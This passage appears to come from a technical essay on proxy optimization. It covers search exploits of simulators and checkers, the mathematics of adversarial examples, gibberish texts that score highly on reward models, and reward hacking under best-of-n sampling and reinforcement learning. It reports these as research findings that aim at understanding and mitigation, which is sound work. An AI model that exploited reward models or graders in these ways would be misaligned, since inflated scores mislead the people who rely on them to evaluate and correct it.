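In a separate experiment, Poudel and colleagues started from a program whose design was very different from the successful ones. After 500 steps, the best result had scored only 6.2 of the 45 points needed to pass the first test. A search can therefore be too local to find a good solution but still find an exploit, if the exploit is closer to the starting point.

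Similar cases have occurred in other fields. *Optimized Three-Dimensional Photovoltaic Structures with LLM guided Tree Search* (2026) reports solar structures with tiers floating in mid-air, because the simulator did not require them to be connected. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes how AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's program-search system, exploited checkers that tested a condition only at separate points instead of everywhere. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts an evolutionary search for prompts that would make a language model give unsafe answers, as scored by a reward model. The search also found prompts that led the reward model to label safe answers as unsafe.

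Copying makes a single scoring mistake much more harmful in these searches. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) warns that one exploit with an inflated score can dominate the choice of parents and make the rest of the search useless. In its system, a second AI agent inspects each program's code, and flagged programs cannot become parents. In a random sample, by contrast, an exploit that a reviewer catches wastes only one draw.

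## The geometry of adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) shows a photograph of an ox that a classifier labels a traffic light after small changes to the pixels. Two research groups first demonstrated such inputs in 2013.

An image classifier gives every class a score and picks the class with the highest score. A search for an adversarial example maximizes the score of a wrong class among all images within a small distance of the original. The score is the proxy, and the true value is how much the image looks like that class. True value hardly changes over such a short distance, so almost any large rise in the score is error. Adversarial examples are an extreme case of error that varies faster than the true value.

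### Why many tiny changes add up

The simplest classifier uses a linear score, which multiplies each of the image's n numbers by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

w_1 × x_1 + … + w_n × x_n.

Suppose that no number may change by more than ε. The score rises most if every number with a positive weight goes up by ε and every number with a negative weight goes down by ε. The total rise is

ε × (|w_1| + … + |w_n|).

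If the weights have an average size of m, this equals εmn, which grows in proportion to n. If each number instead goes up or down by ε at random, most of the changes cancel. The typical effect is then only

ε × √(w_1² + … + w_n²),

or about εm√n when the weights are similar in size.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) proposed that this arithmetic is the main cause of adversarial examples. For example, suppose pixel values lie between 0 and 1 and vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.25. Suppose also that every weight is 0.01 or −0.01 and that ε is 0.01, a change too small for most people to notice.

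| Pixels | Standard deviation of the score between images | Effect of the best change | Typical effect of a random change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.025 | 0.01 (0.4 standard deviations) | 0.001 (0.04) |
| 10,000 | 0.25 | 1 (4 standard deviations) | 0.01 (0.04) |
| 1,000,000 | 2.5 | 100 (40 standard deviations) | 0.1 (0.04) |

With 10,000 pixels, the best of a million random changes would raise the score by about 0.2 standard deviations on average, compared with 4 for the best possible change. A gradient search finds the best change in one step, because the gradient gives the sign of every weight.

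This example depends on the pixels being independent. If all the pixels in an image were always equally bright and all the weights had the same sign, the ordinary variation in scores would also grow in proportion to n, so the best change would be worth only 0.04 standard deviations at any image size. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) likewise notes that linear classifiers are not always vulnerable. A linear score is easy to exploit when it depends on many directions in which ordinary images vary little.

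A similar calculation applies to smooth errors that are not linear. The typical slope given earlier, the error's standard deviation divided by its correlation length ℓ, is for a randomly chosen direction. The error rises about √n times as fast in the steepest direction, which combines the slopes of all n coordinates. With n = 3,072, the size of a CIFAR-10 image, a search can raise the error by three standard deviations by moving only 0.054ℓ. The errors of two options that far apart have a correlation of 0.9985. A correlation length estimated from random pairs can therefore make a proxy look much safer than it is under gradient search.

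### Tests of the linear explanation

Goodfellow and colleagues tested a linear classifier that distinguishes 3s from 7s in MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. They changed each pixel by 0.25 in whichever direction hurt the classifier's accuracy most, which left the digits easy for people to read. The error rate rose from 1.6 to 99 percent.

A single step of the same kind also worked on neural networks. One network got 89.4 percent of the altered digits wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6 percent in its wrong answers. Training on digits with random noise of the same size barely helped, as expected from the arithmetic. A network whose units respond strongly only near particular points got 55.4 percent of the altered digits wrong, but its average confidence in those answers was 1.2 percent.

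Neural networks are not exactly linear, even close to an ordinary image. Many consist of a huge number of linear pieces, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) shows that an image and its adversarial version usually lie on different pieces. A step in the adversarial direction also crosses more pieces than a random step of the same size. These findings rule out the strict form of the linear explanation, but a score can keep rising even as its slope changes from piece to piece, and the success of single steps suggests that it often does. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) point out in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that searches with many small steps work better than single steps, so the changes in slope matter too.

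### When adversarial examples are unavoidable

A second explanation relies on concentration of measure, which means that most of the volume of a high-dimensional space tends to lie close to any region that isn't too small. On a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions, each coordinate of a random point has a standard deviation of about 1/√n, so when n is large, almost all points lie near the equator, whichever direction is chosen as the pole.

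Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, used this fact to limit how far errors can be from ordinary inputs. For a given error rate, the errors are furthest away on average if they form a single cap around one pole. The average distance from a random point to the nearest error is then about

z/√n,

where z is the level that a standard normal variable exceeds with a probability equal to the error rate. With n = 500 and an error rate of 1 percent, this distance is only 0.10. Any other arrangement puts errors closer.

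They then trained a network to distinguish two spheres in 500 dimensions with the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.3. It made no errors on 20 million random points. But a gradient search that stayed on the inner sphere, where the true class never changes, found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random starting points. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

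For an error rate of one in ten million, the formula gives a maximum average distance of about 0.23. Doubling this distance would require an error rate of about 10^−25. The limit disappears only when the error rate is zero, which a simpler network whose form suited the problem achieved after training on 50 million points.

Shafahi and colleagues proved a related theorem for images whose n numbers each lie between 0 and 1. It measures distance as the square root of the sum of squared changes. Suppose that a class is nowhere more than U times as dense as it would be if its images were spread evenly over the whole space, and that the classifier assigns this class to at most half of the space. Then a random image from the class is either misclassified or within a distance ε of an image with a different label, with a probability of at least

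1 − U × exp(−πε²) / (2πε).

This version includes a correction from *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026). If U = 1 and ε = 1, the probability is 99.3 percent. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers, so a distance of 1 can mean changing each number by only 0.0026. That is less than the step between adjacent brightness levels in a standard image file, which has 256 levels.

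The theorem counts any change of label, so it applies even to a perfect classifier, whose label changes only where the true class does. Such a change is not an exploit. The theorem also assumes the classifier must label every possible image, including meaningless noise. It proves only that nearby images with a different label exist, and finding them might be hard.

### Real images have more structure

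The assumption that U is small fails most clearly. Neighbouring pixels in real photographs are strongly correlated, so a class occupies only a tiny fraction of the space of possible images.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated this fraction by fitting a box around all the images of a class, with its sides aligned to the directions in which the images vary. They wrote the volume of the box as e^(−λn). For photographs of vegetable seeds, the average λ rose from 0.80 at 32 by 32 pixels to 2.91 at 96 by 96. At the higher resolution, the theorem guarantees nothing until ε reaches about 160, which is close to the distance of 166 between an all-black and an all-white image of that size.

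Gilmer and colleagues found a similar gap for MNIST. They constructed a set of errors that covered 1 percent of the digits but was at an average distance of 6.59 from them. A real network with an error rate of 0.7 percent had errors at an average distance of only 1.3. So the geometry of the digits allows errors to be much further away than the network's errors are.

More pixels do not necessarily make a problem harder. Shafahi and colleagues considered enlarging MNIST by replacing each pixel with a block of b × b identical pixels. They proved that the distance needed to fool every classifier grows by a factor of b, just as the distances between the images do. In experiments, however, ordinary classifiers became easier to fool on the enlarged digits. CIFAR-10 classifiers were far easier to fool than classifiers of enlarged digits with about the same number of dimensions. Shafahi and colleagues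 attribute much of this difference to the greater complexity of the CIFAR-10 photographs, in which neighbouring pixels are less strongly correlated.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also compared classifiers of the same photographs at resolutions from 64 to 400 pixels a side. They measured the average squared change per pixel needed to fool a classifier on 90 percent of images. The required change generally fell as resolution rose, by factors of about 10 and 30 for two of the models trained on seeds. Copying pixels, as in the enlarged MNIST, would have left the theoretical limit on this change per pixel the same. The researchers leave open whether the images or the networks caused the drop. The networks may be at least partly responsible, since *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) finds adversarial examples even in networks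 with random weights.

Robust classification is possible in principle if the classes occupy small enough regions that are far enough apart. The box measurements support the first condition, but nobody has a practical way to check the second for real photographs. Much better robustness seems achievable, since the changes that fool networks usually don't fool people. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, therefore presents the sphere result as a warning that probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

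Concentration of measure still helps relate errors under random noise to errors found by search. Suppose a classifier gets 1 percent of noisy copies of an image wrong, and the errors lie beyond a flat boundary. If the noise has standard deviation s in each of the image's 150,528 numbers, the boundary is only 2.33s from the original image, while a typical noisy copy is 388s away. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) compares this flat-boundary model with real networks. For one image, the predicted distance to an error was 0.081, and a search found one at 0.159. For another, the predicted distance was 0.246, and a search found an error at 0.189. These rough matches suggest that many nearby errors belong to the same regions that random noise occasionally reaches.

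### Predictive but fragile features

In 2019, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues proposed that classifiers rely on patterns that people can't see but that predict the class. For example, a faint texture might be more common in photographs of cats than of dogs. A search can add this texture to a photograph of a dog without a person noticing.

Their main evidence was an experiment in which they altered images to make an existing classifier assign them to a different class, labelled them with that wrong class, and trained a new classifier on them. Nearly all the labels would look wrong to a person, but the new classifier still learned to recognize ordinary images. The alterations must therefore have contained patterns that really are associated with each class.

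On this account, the classifier has correctly learned that texture predicts the animal in ordinary photographs. It errs on adversarial examples because the search changes the texture without changing the animal. This is compatible with the linear argument, since a score could add up thousands of faint but predictive patterns. Salvatore and colleagues object that fragile features can't be the whole explanation, because robust networks differ from ordinary ones in the overall shape of the regions they assign to each class.

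Research on the internals of neural networks suggests another way for small effects to add up. A network may represent more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap and interfere with one another. According to *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025), networks can learn to suppress this interference on ordinary inputs, where it is usually small, but not when an adversary makes it all push in the same direction. Suppose that 1,000 features each contribute 0.003 in magnitude to an unrelated feature. With random signs, the total is typically about 0.09 in magnitude, but it is 3 if all the signs agree. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) studies this mechanism in small artificial models, where researchers can control the features. It is unclear how much of the vulnerability of large classifiers this mechanism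 explains.

### The shape of the error regions

Gradient searches succeed at finding adversarial examples. Since these searches rarely find isolated spikes, this is evidence that adversarial examples lie in broad regions that the score rises towards. Researchers had first suspected that the examples were isolated pockets among correctly classified images.

Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, estimated how many dimensions these regions have by counting the mutually perpendicular directions in which a step of fixed length changes the classifier's answer. If the score is approximately linear and rises a fraction α as fast in some direction as it does along the gradient, a step in that direction must be 1/α times as long to change the answer. At most 1/α² mutually perpendicular directions can be this steep. If the allowed step is ten times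 the shortest distance to an error, there can be up to 100 such directions.

| Pair of MNIST networks | Average number of directions that fool the first | Number that also fool the second | Random points in the combined region that fool the first | Random points that fool the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 44 | 25 | 99% | 89% |
| Convolutional | 15 | 2 | 80% | 63% |

Most points between these directions are also errors (last two columns), so the directions belong to a connected region. A region with dozens of dimensions is still small in a space with 784. A random step of length 5, the length used in these experiments, moves only about 5/√784 = 0.18 along the gradient. In a similar network, the nearest errors were on average 1.64 away in the adversarial direction, so random steps would rarely reach them. A gradient search doesn't need to find one exact direction, because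 many directions near the gradient also lead to errors.

The numbers for the second network reflect correlation between the proxies' errors. Tramèr and colleagues found that the point where one network's answer changed was only about 0.32 from the point where another's did. Averaging several networks may therefore do little to remove such errors. When Goodfellow and colleagues combined twelve networks, changes designed to fool one of them still fooled the group on 87.9 percent of digits. Shared errors are common but not inevitable. Tramèr and colleagues constructed a version of MNIST on which adversarial examples for a linear model did not fool a quadratic one.

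Salvatore and colleagues examined the whole region that a network confidently assigns to a class, including images that look nothing like that class. They started from random noise and followed the gradient until the network was at least 90 percent confident. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the resulting images had a participation ratio of about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for real photographs of one class.

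They argue that such a large region must pass close to almost every image. In a simplified model with 3,072 dimensions, the average squared distance from a random point to a region falls from about 500 when the region has few dimensions to about 50 when it has all 3,072. Across 18 networks, the more robust ones had regions with fewer dimensions, and those regions were further from random images. However, the search started from random noise, so if a network is easy to fool, the resulting images will be nearly as varied as noise. The participation ratio therefore partly measures how little the search had to change the noise, and it isn't independent evidence of why the network is easy to fool.

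### What a search finds in a smoother classifier

Adversarial training teaches a classifier to give the right answer even after the most harmful small change to each training image. This makes its score smoother around those images and changes what a search for the highest score produces.

When Salvatore and colleagues maximized class scores in an ordinary network, the resulting images looked like noise to people. So did the images from a network that still classified 43 percent of images correctly under attack. The most robust network they illustrated, which classified 71 percent correctly under attack, produced recognizable horses, dogs and deer, but its images for most other classes were unrecognizable.

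Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues had already used this effect to generate images in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (2019). They started from random images with roughly the colours and layout of a class, then maximized that class's score in an adversarially trained network. The results were varied and recognizable, although the network classified only 45 percent of ordinary ImageNet images correctly. A smoother model can be a better target for a search despite lower accuracy, as with the energy models that Costa and colleagues tested. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) reports a similar advantage when a classifier's gradient guides a separate image generator.

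Measuring the quality of these images raised the same problem. Their Inception Score, which rises when another classifier is confident about what the images show, was 259, compared with 233 for BigGAN, a leading image generator at the time. But they did much worse on a measure that compares generated images with real ones, scoring 36.0 against BigGAN's 7.4, where lower is better. Santurkar and colleagues explain that their images are essentially adversarial examples, which tend to make other classifiers confident too.

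Smoothness also doesn't ensure that the classifier has learned the right thing. Santurkar and colleagues trained robust classifiers to distinguish horses from zebras and found that maximizing the score sometimes changed the background instead of the animal. Relying on the background is a broad error that can survive training against small changes.

### Adversarial inputs to reward models

Reward models have similar weaknesses. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) tested two reward models, including one that ranked first on RewardBench 2, a standard benchmark. They trained language models to find high-scoring text that people would recognize as meaningless, using only the scores as feedback. They ran two versions of this search against each reward model.

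| Text | Average score from the top-ranked model (based on Llama) | Average score from the second model (based on Qwen) |
|---|---|---|
| Answers by GPT-5 | 17.5 | 8.1 |
| Random tokens | −3.4 | −7.9 |
| Gibberish from the first search | 33.6 | 16.9 |
| Gibberish from the second search | 43.8 | 14.8 |

Random tokens (the words and word fragments that language models process) almost never outscored GPT-5's answer to the same question, but all 800 texts from the second search did when the top-ranked reward model scored them. A developer who tested the reward model on random text would have concluded that it handles gibberish well.

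The search could start from very poor text and improve gradually. The second search began with an average score of −18.2, and only about 1 percent of the texts beat GPT-5. But the score was not smooth everywhere. In the first search, removing the last 256 of 2,048 tokens lowered the average score from above 30 to about 7.

These results are a reason to be cautious about the light-tailed scores that Kwa and colleagues found on random sequences. But the gibberish searches had no KL penalty, and a penalty might still discourage these texts because ordinary language models would be extremely unlikely to write them.

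Bad answers that a reward model scores highly can also be readable. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) describes a search for answers that one reward model scores highly and another scores poorly. This disagreement helps find bad answers without people having to judge each one, but it can't reveal answers that both models overrate.

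## Drawing many answers from a language model

Language models usually choose their words with some randomness, so one prompt can produce many different answers. Best-of-n sampling draws n answers, scores each with a proxy such as a reward model, and keeps the one with the highest score. It leaves the model unchanged and chooses among its ordinary answers, so it puts less optimization pressure on the proxy than the gibberish searches, which trained models to write text they would otherwise almost never produce. In a 2022 blog post, OpenAI reported that picking the best of 64 answers still outperformed reinforcement learning in WebGPT, a question-answering system that browsed the web.

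### How far selection moves the answers

Researchers often measure the strength of selection by the KL divergence between the selected answers and the model's ordinary ones. To calculate it for best-of-n, let u be the share of the model's answers that score below a given answer. For a random answer, u is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of n, u has the density n × u^(n−1). The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this density over the selected answers. Since ln u averages −1/n among them, the result is

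KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

Best-of-n reaches a divergence of 1.4 with ten draws and 5.9 with 1,000. In OpenAI's early experiments with reinforcement learning, the divergence typically reached about 10 before the true value began to fall. Best-of-n needs about 60,000 draws to reach that divergence.

The calculation treats u as continuous, which is wrong if the model often repeats itself. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the formula is only an upper bound. If a model has two equally likely answers, the divergence can't exceed ln 2, or 0.69, for any number of draws. With ten equally likely answers, the limit is 2.3, but the formula gives 5.9 for 1,000 draws.

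The formula overstates the divergence by at most

2n(n − 1) × (p_1² + p_2² + …),

where p_1, p_2 and so on are the probabilities of the individual answers. A model rarely writes the same long text twice, so this sum is tiny for essays. If it is one in a billion, the formula is off by at most 0.002 at 1,000 draws. For multiple-choice questions, the formula can be badly wrong.

### Overoptimization in 2022

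In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how true value changes as a search optimizes a reward model. Human judgments were too expensive for this, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for the true value. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The proxies were smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, trained on most of those labels.

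Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against d, the square root of the KL divergence. This is a natural scale for Gaussian scores, whose average can rise by at most √2 × d standard deviations. Best-of-n comes close to that limit: for 1,000 draws it is 3.44, and the expected highest score is 3.24. The fitted curves for the average gold score, starting from zero, were

d × (α − β × d) for best-of-n, and

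d × (α − β × ln d) for reinforcement learning.

Here α describes the initial gain and β the later decline, and each method has its own values for both. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that d, or four times the KL divergence. The reinforcement learning curve returns to its starting level at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of its peak. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so their peaks were higher. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using searches of up to 1,000 draws, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

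At equal KL divergence, reinforcement learning achieved less improvement than best-of-n and also less overoptimization. Best-of-n stays close to the original model, and its divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. Reinforcement learning changes the model step by step, and some of those changes increase the divergence without affecting either score. A small but well-aimed change can also affect the scores while adding little divergence. Gao and colleagues therefore advised against using KL divergence to compare how strongly different methods optimize. The two methods looked much more alike when plotted against the proxy score, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

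The gold scores fell after the peak, which independent Gaussian errors can't explain. Gao and colleagues attributed most of the decline to answers unlike those in the proxies' training data. They also warned that the results might not carry over to human judgments, because the gold model and the proxies were all reward models and might be correlated.

### A contest between correct and incorrect answers

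When a problem has a checkable solution, best-of-n succeeds only if the highest-scoring correct answer scores above the highest-scoring incorrect one. Taro Yano and colleagues analyze this condition in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*. Drawing a second answer helps if a correct answer outscores an incorrect one more than half the time. When n is very large, only the upper tails of the score distributions for correct and incorrect answers matter.

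Suppose that the scores of correct answers are Gaussian with mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and those of incorrect answers are Gaussian with mean μ_w and standard deviation σ_w. There are then four phases, apart from ties:

| Higher mean score | Larger spread of scores | Accuracy as n grows |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | Rises towards 100% |
| Incorrect | Correct | Falls at first, then rises towards 100% |
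| Correct | Incorrect | Rises at first, then falls towards zero |
| Incorrect | Incorrect | Falls towards zero |

The third row is the hacking condition, μ_c > μ_w and σ_w > σ_c. The reward model looks useful in a small trial because correct answers score higher on average. But the scores of incorrect answers vary more, so their highest score grows faster as more answers are drawn.

To estimate when the incorrect answers catch up, Yano and colleagues use the leading-order formula for the largest of n Gaussian draws and set the two maxima equal:

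μ_c + σ_c × √(2 ln n) = μ_w + σ_w × √(2 ln n).

The solution is

n* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)).

With a mean gap of 1 and a spread difference of 0.3, the exponent is 1/0.18 = 5.56, so n* is about 259. n* is very sensitive to these inputs. Raising the spread difference to 0.4 lowers n* to 23, while cutting it to 0.15 raises n* to about 4.5 billion.

The best number of draws can be much smaller than n*. Suppose half of all answers are correct, with σ_c = 1, σ_w = 1.3 and the same mean gap of 1. Accuracy rises from 50 percent with one draw to a peak of about 71 percent with 15, then falls to about 64 percent at 259 draws and returns to 50 percent only after more than 3,000. Yano and colleagues acknowledge that n* is a rough crossover point and not an exact optimum, although it agreed well with the best n in their simulations.

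Imperfect scores slow progress even when a correct answer is almost certain to score highest given enough draws. With a perfect checker, selection fails only if all n draws are incorrect, and the chance of that shrinks exponentially with n. With Gaussian scores that have a larger spread among correct answers than incorrect ones, the failure rate falls only roughly like a power of n.

Yano and colleagues then applied six reward models to existing answers to mathematics and programming benchmark problems, with 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairs of problem and language model. About 71 percent of the cases met the hacking condition, but average accuracy still rose with more draws. With one 8-billion-parameter reward model, it rose from 33 percent at 32 draws to 39 percent at 8,192. A possible explanation from the formula is that n* may be far above 8,192 when the two spreads are similar.

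The average also obscures a large drop in accuracy on the problems where hacking occurred, from 16 percent at 256 draws to 5 percent at 8,192 with the same reward model. Some of this drop is expected because the group was defined by hacking. The largest searches also drew on much of the same pool each time, so a few high-scoring answers could decide the result for a problem. Yano and colleagues tried stopping the search early, using an estimate of n* that didn't require knowing which answers were correct. This raised accuracy on these problems from 5 percent to 9 percent and used 28 percent fewer draws, with almost no change in overall accuracy.

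### Where the true value peaks

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, study the same problem without assuming Gaussian scores. Let r(u) be the average true value of answers at proxy rank u. Best-of-n selects rank u with density n × u^(n−1), so r(u) determines the expected true value for every n. If this value rises and then falls, Khalaf and colleagues call the peak the hacking threshold. At the peak,

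∫ r(u) × (1 + n ln u) × u^(n−1) du = 0,

where the integral runs from 0 to 1. The factor 1 + n ln u is positive for roughly the top 1/n of answers and negative for the rest. Increasing n slightly moves probability from the rest to that top group, and at the threshold, the gain and the loss balance.

In their toy example, r(u) is proportional to u^12 × (1 − u), scaled so that its maximum is 1. True value rises with the score up to about the 92nd percentile, then falls to zero at the top. A random answer has an expected true value of 0.19. The highest-scoring of 12 or 13 answers averages 0.68. With 156 draws the average is back to 0.19, and with 1,000 it is only 0.03, much worse than a single random answer.

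If r(u) changes direction at most once, the curve also turns at most once, but a more complicated r(u) can produce several turns. Khalaf and colleagues state that the curve turns at most once for any bounded true value, which is too general. Suppose answers are good if they fall between the 50th and 90th percentiles of the proxy or in the top 0.1 percent, and bad otherwise. The chance of selecting a good answer is 40 percent with one draw, 61 percent with three, 5 percent with 50, and 63 percent with 1,000. Someone who stopped testing at 50 draws would wrongly conclude that drawing more answers could only do harm.

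In one experiment, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 summaries of a single Reddit post and reversed the relation between proxy and true value among the top-scoring summaries. Reversing it for just the top 5 percent made ordinary best-of-n noticeably worse. With about 50 or more draws, a softer rule that sometimes picks lower-scoring summaries achieved about 10 percent more true value than best-of-n.

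They also trained small reward models on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons labelled by another reward model, whose scores served as the true value. Some of the training sets had errors in a quarter of the labels. When the true value peaked and then fell, they could find the peak and choose n accordingly. The method is useful only if someone can measure the true value of a sample of answers at least once.

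### Correlation among repeated draws

Draws from the same model with the same prompt and settings are independent, so a lucky error in one answer doesn't make a lucky error in another more likely. But the model may repeat the same few answers, so many draws can still contain only a few different errors. Draws can also look correlated when researchers pool many prompts, because some prompts are easier than others.

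Bay and Yearick measured these effects separately:

| Quantity | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Correlation due to changes in a model's success rate between sessions on the same problem | 0.0007 |
| Correlation due to differences in difficulty between problems | 0.41 to 0.61 |
| Effective number of final answers among 256 draws | About 13 (median) |

The first and last estimates come from a small Llama model that answered each of 500 mathematics problems 256 times. Bay and Yearick compared five separate sessions for the first estimate. The difficulty estimates come from two larger Llama models on two mathematics benchmarks, with 10,000 answers per problem.

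The large correlation due to difficulty matters when measuring a benchmark average. By Kish's formula, 10,000 answers to one problem give only about as much information about that average as two answers to different problems. This correlation doesn't limit a search on one prompt, where every draw has the same difficulty.

The effective number of answers is

1 / (p_1² + p_2² + …),

where each p is now the probability of a final answer, such as "12", regardless of the reasoning before it. The same sum, taken over complete texts, appears in Beirami and colleagues' bound. This number indicates how soon a vote among the draws settles. For the small Llama model, a single answer was correct 27 percent of the time. The most common answer was correct on 45 percent of problems, and the vote hardly improved after about 64 draws. Yet on 88 percent of problems, at least one of the 256 answers was correct.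 Where the most common answer is wrong, further draws only make the vote more certain to be wrong.

Repeated answers also limit how large an error best-of-n can select if the proxy scores only the final answer, because identical answers then have identical errors. With 13 equally likely answers and independent Gaussian errors, the largest error among 256 draws averages about 1.67 standard deviations, compared with 2.82 if every draw had its own error. But most reward models score the whole text and may give two solutions different scores even if both end in "12", in which case there are more than 13 different errors.

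The effective number of answers is also a poor measure of the risk from rare exploits. An answer that appears on average once in 1,000 draws barely changes the sum of squares, but a search over 256 draws has a 23 percent chance of including it.

### Exploits concentrated on a few prompts

Differences between prompts do affect how often searches find something rare. Let θ be the chance that one draw on a given prompt is correct, and let s be the average of θ over all prompts. Bay and Yearick prove that the chance of at least one correct answer in n draws, averaged over prompts, is at most

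1 − (1 − s)^n.

The proof uses Jensen's inequality. On a prompt with success rate θ, all n draws fail with probability (1 − θ)^n. This is a convex function of θ, so its average over prompts is at least its value at the average θ. For two or more draws, the two are equal only if every prompt has the same success rate.

Nothing in this argument depends on the answers being correct. If θ is instead the chance that a draw is an exploit, the same inequality shows that uneven rates across prompts make a search less likely to include one. Suppose again that one draw in 10,000 is an exploit on average, and that each search draws 1,000 answers to a random prompt:

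| Share of prompts with any exploits | Exploit rate on those prompts | Chance that a search includes an exploit | Chance on a vulnerable prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.01% | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| 10% | 0.1% | 6.3% | 63% |
| 1% | 1% | 1.0% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 0.1% | 100% |

A search includes 0.1 exploits on average in every row, as it did when exploits occurred in clusters of neighbours. The lower average chance of including an exploit doesn't help someone who needs an answer to a vulnerable prompt, because nearly every search on that prompt will include one. It would also help little if users could choose prompts to trigger exploits.

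An auditor with a fixed number of draws should therefore spread them over many prompts. In the third row, 10,000 draws have about a 10 percent chance of finding an exploit if they are split evenly over ten prompts, and a 63 percent chance if each is on a different prompt.

Uneven success rates across problems also explain why finding correct answers can take so many draws. Bay and Yearick show that if these rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1, the share of problems still unsolved after n draws falls like n^(−α). When α is small, the model's success rate is close to zero on many problems. With α = 0.3, halving the unsolved share takes about ten times as many draws.

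### Less varied answers after training

Post-training, which turns a model that only continues text into a useful assistant, usually makes its answers less varied. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) measured this loss in 13 versions of the open model Olmo 3, using 15 tasks and four measures of diversity. In the versions trained to reason at length, more of the loss occurred while the model learned to imitate example answers, whereas in the ordinary assistant versions, more of it occurred during later training on preferences. The study found that the loss was built into the models' parameters and wasn't caused by the format of writing out reasoning before answering.

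According to *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026), larger Qwen and Llama models had more varied outputs than smaller ones before post-training but less varied outputs afterwards. More post-training examples reduced variety further.

Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers has a similar effect. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) compared the correct answers of a Qwen 2.5 model before and after GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method. One diversity score fell from 0.59 to 0.38 on grade-school mathematics and from 0.42 to 0.32 on a harder benchmark. Diversity scores are also proxies, and they can move in opposite directions. Another training method in the same comparison raised this score to 0.99 on the grade-school problems but lowered a second diversity score from 0.45 to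 0.40.

In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe models that, during training, become more accurate on a single attempt but less likely to succeed at least once in many attempts. They attribute this to continued training on problems the model can already solve, which concentrates probability on a few solutions. On difficult benchmarks, models trained only on problems with no observed successes were more likely than the original model to succeed at least once in 256 attempts.

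A model's answers can become less varied without losing useful options. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) points out that a fall in entropy, a standard measure of randomness in a model's output, can reflect fewer errors, less redundant wording or the loss of correct strategies. Each affects a search differently. Removing redundant wording may leave the set of solutions unchanged, but it also removes small variations that a reward model might score too highly.

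Suppose that training reduces a model's possible answers from 100 equally likely ones to ten, and that each answer has its own fixed Gaussian error. A search of 64 draws would include about 47 different answers before training and all ten afterwards. The expected largest error falls from about 2.2 standard deviations to 1.5, but the search also has fewer chances to find an unusually good answer.

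The risk of an exploit depends on which answers remain after training. If one of the original 100 answers is an exploit, the search has a 47 percent chance of including it before training. That chance falls to zero if training removes the exploit, but rises to 99.9 percent if the exploit is one of the ten answers that remain.

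## Training a policy by reinforcement learning

Best-of-n runs a separate search for every prompt, while reinforcement learning adjusts the parameters that produce a model's answers to all prompts, so each option is a whole policy rather than a single answer. A change that makes an exploit more likely on one prompt can also make it more likely on thousands of others.

### How learning on one prompt changes others

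Let π(y|x) be the probability that a policy gives answer y to prompt x. If a small training step reinforces this answer, the logarithm of the probability of answer y′ to another prompt x′ changes in proportion to

∇ ln π(y|x) · ∇ ln π(y′|x′),

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the model's parameters. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) collects these products in a table that covers all pairs of prompts and answers. If each prompt had its own parameters, the product would be zero for any two different prompts. Prompts in a real network share parameters, so a step that improves the answers to some prompts can make others worse, an effect that *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies.

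A simple model shows what sharing does to exploits. Suppose that a single parameter controls how often a model tries a certain exploit, so that it has the same probability p on every prompt. The grader accepts the exploit on a fraction f of prompts. When the model answers honestly, it succeeds with probability h. Its average score is

p × f + (1 − p) × h.

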